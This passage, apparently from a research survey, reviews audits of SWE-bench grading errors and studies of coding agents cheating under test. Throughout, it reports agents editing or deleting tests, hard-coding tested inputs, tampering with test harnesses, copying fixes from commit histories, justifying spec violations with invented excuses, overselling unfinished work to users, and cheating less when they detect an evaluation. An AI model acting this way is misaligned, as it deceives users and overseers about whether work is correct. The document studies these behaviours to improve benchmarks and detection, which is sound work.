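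A "resolved" verdict means a patch passed the benchmark's tests. Several teams have audited these verdicts and found many incorrect patches that passed and many correct ones that failed. Most audits examined patches from 2024 and 2025 agents, so their error rates may not hold for models that score 95%.

### Wrong patches that pass

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches from three agents, all of which had passed the Verified tests. They first ran the rest of each project's tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed along with the fix, so it can miss a patch that breaks something tested in another file. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed the wider tests. In one Django task, the agent had to encode session data in an older format. Its patch produced data that Django's existing decoder for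 that format apparently could not read, but the decoder's test was in a file that SWE-bench did not run.

To find faults that no existing test covers, the team built PatchDiff, a differential testing tool. It gives a language model the agent's patch, the developer's patch and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes on one patch and fails on the other. PatchDiff found such tests for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Of those 260 patches, 215 had passed all the developers' tests.

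A difference from the developer's version may be harmless, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. One of the incorrect patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but its check also rejected ordinary points when automatic evaluation was off. The patch skipped the check in that mode, so SymPy accepted points with imaginary coordinates. GenProg's patches had similarly removed an overflow check in libtiff.

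The undecided cases mostly reflect gaps in the issues. In one, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure, because Python couldn't save the figure's drawing canvas. A reloaded figure still had a canvas after the developer's fix, but not after the agent's. The only request in the issue was to stop the crash, so more testing would not show which behaviour was right.

Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that 11% of the 877 patches are incorrect, which inflates the agents' scores by about six points. The estimate counts all 51 undecided patches as correct. Counting them all as incorrect would raise the 11% to about 31%, so most of the uncertainty comes from details missing from the issues.

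Some wrong verdicts come from the grading program. It reads each test's result from a text log, and Yu and colleagues found while building UTBoost that it often misread the entries. In one Django task, an entry spanned two lines, and the program recorded a line of description, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. After they corrected the log reader, 79 patches that had counted as resolved on SWE-bench Verified failed. GenProg's test harness had a similar bug that counted crashes of the PHP test script as passes.

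UTBoost also uses GPT-4o to write additional tests, which exposed 92 wrong patches across 26 Verified tasks. A SWE-bench Lite task shows how official tests can miss such errors. A curve-fitting function in the plotting library Seaborn had to handle missing data, but the official test only used data with values missing from both x and y. A patch that raised an error when only x had missing values therefore passed. Correcting the log reader and adding the tests lowered the leading agent's score on Verified from 55.0% to 53.6%.

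In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found far more. Their tool first writes tests for any code near the fix that the existing tests never run. A model then writes deliberately wrong patches that still pass, and the tool adds tests to reject them. This is a form of mutation testing that uses only mutants that already pass the tests.

The SWE-ABS team collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The team's strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), while UTBoost's tests rejected only 105. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Of 100 rejected patches that the team sorted by cause, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others. On a sample of 150 Pro tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified, so harder tasks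 do not necessarily have better tests.

The 19.8% figure may be too high. SWE-ABS writes its tests using the developer's patch, and for 53 of the 500 tasks the first version of the new tests required details specific to that patch. The team inspected every task to find these tests, then corrected them. Even after the correction, leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, so about a tenth of the tasks account for 23% of the rejections. Agents may have made more mistakes on those tasks, but some of the corrected tests may also still be too narrow.

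The team's main example is open to the same doubt. The request, a Django issue, was for the PostgreSQL client code to pass the database password through an environment variable. Environment variables must be text, so the developer's patch converts the password to text first. Patches from 25 agents omit the conversion and fail if the password is a number. SWE-ABS counts them as wrong, although the team's summary of the request does not mention numeric passwords. Programmers might disagree about whether the agents missed an edge case or whether numeric passwords are outside the specification.

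### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also reject good patches, as the Verified task django-16667 shows. Django has a form element with separate menus for the year, month and day of a date. If a request supplied an extremely large number for one of them, Django crashed with an OverflowError. A patch has to stop the crash, but the issue doesn't specify what the form element should return instead.

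The existing code returns the submitted values when a date is invalid in some other way. A developer could follow that precedent for very large numbers, which would stop the crash and keep the behaviour consistent. But the official test requires the exact string "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue, so this sensible patch fails and scores the same as no patch. An agent that passes has guessed the string, inferred it from the repository or recalled it from training.

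Aggarwal and Hu (2026) use this task in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* to illustrate what they call an overspecified test. A test is overspecified if it would reject a correct fix that a competent developer might reasonably write after reading the specification but not the tests or the original fix.

OpenAI had already found many such tests by hand. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 Verified tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks:

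- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation. The tests for one task in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions this name, so a patch that solves the problem without it fails as soon as the test file loads.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy developer had fixed three issues in a single change. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
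- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

To check a whole benchmark more cheaply, Aggarwal and Hu gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the issue text and the tests for each task, but not the developer's fix. Each model rated the task from 1 to 4, and the pair flagged it as overspecified if both gave it at least 3. On 206 tasks held out for validation, the pair flagged 89% of those that human reviewers had found overspecified and 4% of those that looked sound. Judging both full benchmarks and the validation tasks cost $94.

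The pair flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). On Verified, the 30 best submissions resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

Flagged tasks might be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also tested whether overly strict tests were causing the failures. They took 2,186 patches for flagged tasks that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the test requirements that the issue did not support, and they reran the patches against the relaxed tests. A relaxed test still had to fail on the original code and pass on the developer's fix. For comparison, they did the same with 417 failed patches for tasks that neither model had flagged.

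| Tasks | Instructions for relaxing the tests | Failed patches that then passed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both models | Use the two models' findings | 61% of 2,186 |
| Flagged by both models | Decide without the findings whether to relax anything | 49% of 2,186 |
| Flagged by neither model | Decide without the findings whether to relax anything | 0% of 417 |
| Flagged by neither model | Loosen one requirement in any case | 29% of 417 |

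The 61% does not measure how many patches were correct, because loosening almost any test lets more patches through, right or wrong, as the control in the last row shows. Five tasks supplied 96 of the 120 patches that passed in this control. Aggarwal and Hu inspected some of these patches and found that in four of the five tasks the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Still, the rate was twice as high on flagged tasks, where the passing patches were spread over most of the tasks. The 0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Claude Opus 5.5, which declined to change those tests, was also one of the judges and may just have repeated its own verdict.

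People can also disagree about whether a test is too strict. One of the flagged tasks is a Django issue about displaying JSON data. Ahmed and colleagues counted a patch for it as wrong because the patch mishandled a value with no valid JSON form. Aggarwal and Hu point out that such a value can't be stored as JSON, and their relaxed test leaves it out. All 20 failed patches that they reran for this task passed the relaxed test.

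In its February audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch from Verified to Pro, but it withdrew that advice in July. An automated filter had flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. A researcher, working from reviews by AI agents, judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the 731), while teams of five engineers found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

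OpenAI's 30% is close to Aggarwal and Hu's 35%, but the two figures count different defects. OpenAI's includes tasks whose tests are too weak. That was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Aggarwal and Hu counted only tests that are too strict, and they couldn't measure false alarms on Pro because they had no Pro tasks known to be sound. One commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole public set alone and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

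### Why the two kinds of error do not cancel

If tests wrongly accept some patches and wrongly reject others, the total score could still be about right. Suppose an agent writes correct patches for 400 of 500 tasks. The tests reject 60 of these and accept 60 of the 100 wrong patches. The agent scores 80%, as it should, but 15% of the patches that passed are wrong and 60% of those that failed are correct.

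This matters to anyone who uses the individual verdicts. A developer who merges every passing patch would merge 60 wrong ones. A build-test-patch loop with the same tests would stop at those 60 wrong patches and keep changing the 60 correct patches that fail. Training on these results would reward the model for those wrong patches and penalise it for those correct ones.

The totals don't balance in practice either. The five agents with the highest official scores in the SWE-ABS study also appear in Aggarwal and Hu's results, so it is possible to work out what each correction does to their scores on Verified:

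| Agent | Official score | With SWE-ABS tests | Counting patches that pass relaxed tests | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 87.8% | 71.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 86.0% | 74.0% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 84.4% | 71.4% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 83.8% | 69.2% |

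Rovo Dev ranks last of the five agents under the SWE-ABS tests and second under the relaxed ones. The agents' official scores span 2.4 points, and either correction changes them by much more than that, so the leaderboard order is very weak evidence of which agent is better.

With both corrections, each of the five is three to eight points below its official score. These figures are rough. SWE-ABS may reject some correct patches, and Aggarwal and Hu describe their gains as upper bounds. Nobody has run the strengthened tests on the patches that passed the relaxed ones, and some of those patches would probably fail.

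Fixing one kind of error can cause the other. SWE-ABS added tests to catch wrong patches, which made the tests too narrow in 53 tasks, and loosening strict tests let incomplete patches through in Aggarwal and Hu's control. A team that revises a benchmark therefore needs both known-correct and known-wrong patches to check for both kinds of error.

### Why some of these rates do not apply to the whole benchmark

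OpenAI's figure of 59.4% covers only the Verified tasks it reviewed, which were ones its model often failed. Flawed tests can cause failures, so flawed tasks are probably more common in that group than in the whole benchmark. Suppose 100 of 500 tasks have flawed tests, and a model often fails 80 of those and 60 of the 400 sound ones. Reviewers would find flaws in 80 of the 140 often-failed tasks, or 57%, although the rate in the whole benchmark is 20%.

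Aggarwal and Hu's results show how strong this effect is on Verified. Their two models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best submissions resolved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the submissions resolved. OpenAI's audit found about 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed even if every task outside the audit's sample is sound.

Error rates from patches chosen because they looked suspicious also can't be applied to all passing patches. Wang and colleagues found that 22 of 77 patches, or 29%, were incorrect, but PatchDiff had already flagged all 77 as behaving differently from the developer's fix. The rate for all passing patches must be lower unless most of the undecided ones are also wrong. UTBoost's extra tests rejected 92 of 584 patches, or 16%, counting only the 26 tasks where those tests had found a gap in the official ones.

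The 61% in Aggarwal and Hu's study has the narrowest base of these figures, because it covers only patches that were written for flagged tasks and failed no regression test. It therefore doesn't mean that the grader was wrong in 61% of all SWE-bench failures. Their 23% is a better guide to the whole benchmark, because the two models judged every task. Correcting the 23% for the error rates Aggarwal and Hu measured barely changes it, but they measured those rates on clear cases, and borderline tasks may be harder to judge.

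### Memorised fixes

According to OpenAI, the flaws in those 82 or so Verified tasks made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person. But Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, failing only about 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones.

OpenAI attributes earlier results of this kind to contamination, meaning that a model saw the benchmark's tasks or fixes during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned this parameter and noted that Django had probably added it around version 4.1.

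OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. It gave GPT-5 the fix for each task and up to 15 turns to draw the details out of another model. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of some fixes or issue texts. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the exact pattern that the developer had used to correct Django's username check. GPT-5's questions could have given answers away, so OpenAI used a separate model to check for this and reviewed the strongest cases by hand. It did not report how many tasks each model knew, so the results show that contamination exists but not how much it adds to a score.

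Models may also pass these tasks by inferring unstated details from nearby code, as a good programmer often can. Among the tasks that had looked sound to human reviewers, Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four because the tests required a detail that the issue left open, such as the order of a list. Nearly all the top submissions passed them anyway, so agents often seem to make the same choice as the developer. Newer models may be better at this.

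Memorising a fix is different from overfitting. Suppose a model learned the carrier's faulty code and its correction from public data during training. It would write `ceil` from memory, and the patch would be right for every weight, but the result would be weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar tariff. A model could work out the `round` patch with no memory of the task, but that patch would still undercharge for a 2.2 kg parcel.

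Weak tests and memorisation also need different remedies. Held-out tests can expose the round patch, but a memorised correct patch passes them. Tasks newer than the model's training data guard against memorisation, but Wu and colleagues note that these can also have weak tests. They also warn that comparing scores on old and new tasks doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation, because the tasks differ. For example, EviACT with Claude Opus 5.5 did far better on Verified than on the recent tasks of SWE-bench Live. Memorisation and harder tasks could each explain part of this gap.

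A model can also look up the answer while it works. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. Removing later commits from the agent's workspace prevents this, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

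### When the text and the tests disagree

In django-16667, the issue doesn't specify the return value, and the test requires an arbitrary one. In another flagged task, the issue and the test contradict each other. Pylint used to keep its data in a hidden folder in the user's home directory. The issue is a request to follow a common standard that puts such data under `~/.local/share`, but the test requires the folder for cached files. None of the 30 best submissions resolved the task. All 30 passed when Aggarwal and Hu relaxed the test to accept either location.

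If a team freezes both this issue and this test and then starts a repair loop, no patch can satisfy both. Locking the files stops the model from tampering with the test, but it also keeps the mistake in place for every round. A patch that follows the issue fails, and the model then receives an evidence bundle that points to the wrong folder for the data. The loop ends with either a patch that violates the issue's text or no patch. Benchmark audits do not show whether a model in this position would comply, report the conflict or try to get round the test.

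Overspecified tests also make gains from feedback harder to interpret. Tao and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on Verified and Pro by showing it the output of the benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests. For a task like django-16667, that output could reveal the required string and let an agent pass when it had failed only because the issue omitted that string. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning missing requirements rather than from diagnosing faults in the code. This is a legitimate use of feedback for a developer who puts requirements in tests, but it is weaker evidence that the model can work out why code is wrong.

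The people responsible for the specification should look for such conflicts before the loop starts, while they can still change it. They can apply Aggarwal and Hu's question to each test and, where a reasonable fix would fail, either loosen the test or add the missing requirement to the specification. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a revised version of Pro, corrected 102 tasks this way, 75 of them because their tests were too narrow.

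Both remedies have drawbacks. Adding requirements to the text changes the task and may make it easier, so scores from before and after are not comparable. Loosening a test may let wrong patches through. For example, Aggarwal and Hu's relaxed Pylint test would accept `/tmp/pylint`, a temporary-file folder that neither the issue nor the original test allows.

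## Whether models leave the tests and the specification alone

If a test contradicts the specification, a model in a repair loop can follow the specification and fail the test, satisfy the test and violate the specification, or stop and report the conflict. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such conflicts to see what models would do.

### Tests that contradict the task

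Zhong and colleagues took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter each task's tests in two ways. A "one-off" change replaces one expected value with a wrong one. A "conflicting" change keeps the right value and adds a check with a different expected value for the same input. For the parcel code, a one-off change might turn fee(3) = 6 into fee(3) = 7, while a conflicting change would require both, so the correct ceil patch would fail in either case.

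For the SWE-bench tasks, the team discarded any altered test that passed with the developer's fix or with the unrepaired code. It also dropped tasks where the developer's fix failed the original tests in the team's environment, which left 349 tasks. LiveCodeBench had no reference solutions, so the team could not do a similar check there.

The agents could read and edit the tests. They had up to ten submissions and saw which tests failed after each one. Their instructions were to implement the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the task. Zhong and colleagues therefore counted every pass as cheating.

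GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. The lower figure makes sense because an agent can pass a one-off test by special-casing one input, while a conflicting pair of tests requires two different outputs for the same input. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, OpenAI's o3 passed 49%, and the average for all eight models was 38%. On LiveCodeBench, where each problem needs only a short program, GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks and 1% of the conflicting ones.

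More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, perhaps because they understood the code sooner and had more turns left to deal with the test.

The agents cheated mostly by editing the tests or writing special cases for the tested inputs. They also changed how the program compared values or made its results depend on earlier calls. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, edits to the tests made up more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of cases, so locking the test files would do less to stop them.

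### Does every pass violate the specification?

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) used 349 SWE-bench tasks with tests altered in the same style and classified each altered check by what it tested. In 251 tasks (72%), the check concerned behaviour that the issue specifies. In 47 it concerned something closely related but unstated, and in 51 nothing in the issue determined the right answer. For example, one SymPy issue was about stacking empty matrices, but the altered test required a wrong entry in a matrix product. A patch that passes this test breaks multiplication without contradicting anything in the issue.

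This weakens the claim that every pass violates the specification, but it can't explain the high rates. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks, or about 265. If the original benchmark has the same mix, GPT-5 passed at least 167 of the 251 tasks where the issue and the test disagreed, or two thirds, even if it passed all of the other 98.

It is harder to tell why a model follows a test that contradicts its task. One Django task was to stop using two outdated option names for MySQL databases, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority over its replacement. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the altered test and justified the behavior as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse. The cheating rate measures what the code does, so it includes honest misunderstandings.

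Such explanations can also mislead a reviewer. Claude Opus 4 accepted the backward-compatibility argument when it checked the transcripts for cheating. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

### Instructions, test access and a way to stop

Instructions made a large difference on the short problems. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on LiveCodeBench tasks where the tests conflict with the specification, and every prompt included an instruction not to modify the tests. In the loosest prompt, they also told the model to implement the specification and pass all the tests. Doing both is impossible on these tasks, so the contradictory request may explain some of the cheating under that prompt. They left out the demand to pass the tests in a second prompt, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. The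 strictest prompt, which included an instruction to stop if the model found a flawed test, reduced the cheating rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

The effect was much smaller on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Replacing a loose prompt with the strict one reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

The strict prompt describes the exact situation the model will face, which a developer usually can't do. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) studies this problem using command-line tasks that contain planted shortcuts. An ordinary program can detect when an agent uses one, so the measurement doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgement. Efroni varies how much the prompt reveals about the shortcut, to distinguish warnings that work only against a known shortcut from those that also work against unanticipated ones.

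In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered the models' scores on the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only kept those scores up and prevented models from editing the tests, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. It did not stop models from fitting the code to what the tests expected.

Allowing several submissions with feedback raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38% and the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common contradictory tests are. If 100 of 1,000 tasks had contradictory tests, feedback would add about 27 legitimate passes and five cheated ones.

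On SWE-bench, giving the model a way to stop worked better than the stricter instructions. Zhong and colleagues let it submit a phrase that flagged the task for a person and ended the run. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, with little loss of performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. This option is easy to add to a repair loop, since the controller needs only one outcome besides passing the tests and running out of budget.

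Models are also more likely to cheat when they see that an earlier cheat was accepted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

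Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Many repair loops include failed patches in the model's history. Vaid's agents copied teammates rather than their own earlier attempts, but the result is still a reason to keep rejected cheats out of any history that several agents share.

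### Tampering when the tests are sound

A model can pass ordinary tasks honestly, so it should cheat less often on them than on impossible ones. The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* gives figures for ordinary tasks, based on an automated review of attempts by one model, Qwen-Turbo, on its training tasks. Besides test-oracle tampering and visible-test overfitting, it counts evaluation-harness tampering, which means changing how the tests run, such as which ones the harness selects or how long it lets them run.

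| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Resolved when the behaviour occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Test-oracle tampering | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Visible-test overfitting | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| All attempts | – | 59.99% |

These rates include suspicious behaviour as well as proven cheating. In the team's example of test-oracle tampering, an agent added its own test file to Django's test directory despite an instruction to leave the tests alone. In the example of harness tampering, an agent planned to skip some tests on software versions that lacked the tested feature, which developers also do for good reasons.

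Attempts with these behaviours succeeded less often than average. The Qwen team takes this as a sign that its protections had made tampering less effective. But agents may also turn to shortcuts when a task is already going badly, and the figures are consistent with both explanations. By contrast, 72.34% of attempts that retrieved an existing solution succeeded, though these made up only 4.32% of attempts.

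A model trained on test results can learn to rely on such shortcuts. In the Qwen team's experiment, a model trained without a monitor used flagged shortcuts in an average of 37.76% of attempts on three versions of SWE-bench. When the team penalised flagged behaviour during training, this fell to 1.31%, and the share of tasks resolved without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The monitor mainly checked for agents retrieving existing fixes, so the experiment is weaker evidence about edits to tests.

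Held-out tests may add little to other ways of detecting deliberate cheating. *EvilGenie* compares them with a language model that reviews the solution and with a check for edited test files. The reviewing model was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection only minimally. But the problems came from LiveCodeBench, where the programs are short and hard-coded answers are easy to see. In *ImpossibleBench*, reviewing models did much worse on SWE-bench. Held-out tests also remain useful for catching honest mistakes like the round patch.

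### Reports from real coding sessions

Researchers design benchmarks to tempt agents into misbehaving, so the results don't show how often agents do this when people use them at work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 real sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce staff's own use of coding agents. It used a language model to check for "overselling", where the agent presented its work as more complete or better verified than it was.

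| Collection | Sessions judged | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 1.8% |
| Transluce | 3,627 | 0.1% |

In one session, the agent had to convert a project's integration tests after a feature was removed. It deleted a failing test that it had not managed to convert and mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning, but its summary to the user reported the integration tests as converted, with a tick. Zhang also describes agents that reasoned they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them.

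The 1.8% figure isn't a rate of test tampering, because most of the overselling did not have to involve tests. It also counts only severe cases, where the behaviour was blatant or had serious consequences, so including milder cases would raise it. Zhang designed the criteria for severe cases to avoid false alarms.

The large gap between the two collections suggests that the rate depends heavily on who uses the agents and for what. The sessions can't be used to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks.

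User complaints are even less suitable for estimating a rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified incidents from public posts. A language model classified 45 of them as test tampering. Nobody knows how many sessions these came from, and a user who trusts a summary like the one in Zhang's example may never notice that a test is missing.

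### Whether the newest models cheat less

In December 2026, several news outlets reported that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their competitors. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety benchmarks that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December. The tracker gives a cheating rate for each of 20 models, which is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

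| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figure for Gemini 4 Neon is from Gray Swan's own page, and the others are from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, is much closer to them than to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the difference between developers may partly reflect the age or size of their models.

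The scenarios cover agent work in general. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one in which an agent had to free space in a shared cache and deleted a file that another team was still using. A low score on these scenarios is encouraging, but it doesn't show what the model would do with a failing test that contradicts the specification. Biyani and Dvijotham report a cheating rate of 81% in that situation for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but they don't explain how they measured it.

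A model may also cheat less because it recognises that it is being evaluated. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, then added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, whereas for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a low cheating rate on an obvious benchmark could understate how often the same model cheats elsewhere.

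### Proving that a test contradicts its task

Aggarwal and Hu asked a model to find faulty tests before the loop started, but this requires trusting the model's answer. Biyani and Dvijotham's tool, SpecGuard, instead tries to produce a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks proofs.

SpecGuard uses a language model in three separate roles:

1. A specification agent reads the issue and the code, but not the tests, and writes a program in Lean that computes the intended behaviour.
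2. A test agent translates the tests into Lean without judging whether they are right.
3. A certifier writes a connector, which runs the Lean specification on the input from each test and compares the output with the result that the test requires.

If every translated test has a connection and at least one of them fails, the kernel checks a proof of this. Any implementation that follows the Lean specification must fail the same test, so no implementation f can satisfy both sides:

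`there is no f such that Spec(f) and Test(f)`

In one Django task, the issue requires years to have four digits. The Lean specification pads years with leading zeros, so year 1 becomes "0001", but the altered test expects "001". The kernel computes both, finds that they differ, and accepts the certificate. The proof is easy here, but it is difficult to write a specification, a translation and a connector that match the original task, and Lean can't check whether they do.

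The table shows the results on the 349 tasks with one-off changes. A miss means SpecGuard found no conflict where there was one, and a false alarm means it reported a conflict on the unaltered task.

| Model | Conflicts detected | Of all tasks, certified | Missed | Inconclusive | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
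| Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |

For comparison, Biyani and Dvijotham had GPT-5.6 Sol inspect each task and vote five times. This detected 60.2% of the conflicts, slightly more than SpecGuard did with the same model, and raised false alarms on only 2.3% of the original tasks. But it labeled the other 39.8% of the altered tasks free of conflict, whereas SpecGuard usually returned "inconclusive" when it failed to detect a conflict. SpecGuard's advantages are therefore that it seldom clears a broken task and that anyone can recheck its certificates. It also cost less, at $0.26 per task compared with $0.84.

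A user can also hold back the inconclusive tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this would catch about 92% of the conflicted tasks but delay about 24% of the sound ones.

The false alarms matter more if conflicts are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks contain a conflict. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, SpecGuard would flag about 29 of them, along with 57 of the 950 tasks without a conflict, so about two thirds of its warnings would be wrong. The true false-alarm rate may be lower than 6%, since audits have found that some original SWE-bench tests also contradict their issues, and flagging those would be correct.

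### How far to trust a certificate

A Lean specialist inspected 60 of the certificates by hand and judged 52 faithful to the task, two weak and six spurious. All 15 from Claude Fable 5 were faithful, while four of Kimi K3's 15 were spurious. In a Matplotlib task, the altered test wrongly expected an error when saving a figure. The certifier's connector reported a failure without checking what the test required, so the verdict was correct but the proof was unrelated to the test. A valid proof is no help if the model has misstated the theorem, which it can do as easily as it can weaken a test.

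Of the 99 wrong verdicts that Biyani and Dvijotham examined, 69% arose in the connector, which matches the specification to the tests, and none arose in the proof checking. When they gave the test agent both the original and the altered test, the share of conflicts certified with GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 51.1% to 67.0%, because the agent could see which requirement had changed. A team reviewing a change to an existing test would also have both versions.

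An agent is sometimes right to answer "inconclusive." In the SymPy task, the Lean specification described only the shapes of stacked matrices, so the connector could not evaluate an entry in a matrix product unless the agent guessed what the specification required.

Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 conflicts that arose naturally in Python projects in 2026. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard reported a conflict in nine and certified eight of those. It found no conflict in one and was inconclusive on the other 12. These results show that the method can work on real mistakes. But Biyani and Dvijotham found the cases by searching for complaints about incorrect tests, so the results don't show how well it would work on conflicts nobody has noticed.

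SpecGuard assumes that the task description is right and that the tests may be wrong, but its proof shows only that the two disagree. In the Pylint task where the issue and the official test name different folders, a proof could establish the conflict, but the maintainers would still have to decide which folder they wanted. A repair loop with a frozen specification can only stop, report the conflict, and start again once they have corrected the issue or the test.

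## Repair checked by proof

Tests check only a sample of a program's permitted inputs. When the specification is a formula, a tool called a verifier can try to prove that the code satisfies it for every permitted input. A repair loop can then give the model the verifier's messages instead of test results, and stop when the proof succeeds.

### From a tariff to a formula

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny method lists its preconditions (what must be true of its inputs) after `requires`, and its postconditions (what must be true of its output) after `ensures`. The method below computes the parcel fee for a weight of g grams. Each pass through the loop adds 1 to the fee and 1,000 grams to the weight the fee covers.

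```
method Fee(g: int) returns (fee: int)
  requires g > 0
  ensures fee >= 5
  ensures g <= 2000 + 1000 * (fee - 5)
  ensures fee > 5 ==> g > 2000 + 1000 * (fee - 6)
{
  fee := 5;
  var covered := 2000;
  while covered + 1000 <= g
    invariant fee >= 5
    invariant covered == 2000 + 1000 * (fee - 5)
    invariant fee > 5 ==> g > covered - 1000
  {
    covered := covered + 1000;
    fee := fee + 1;
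  }
}
```

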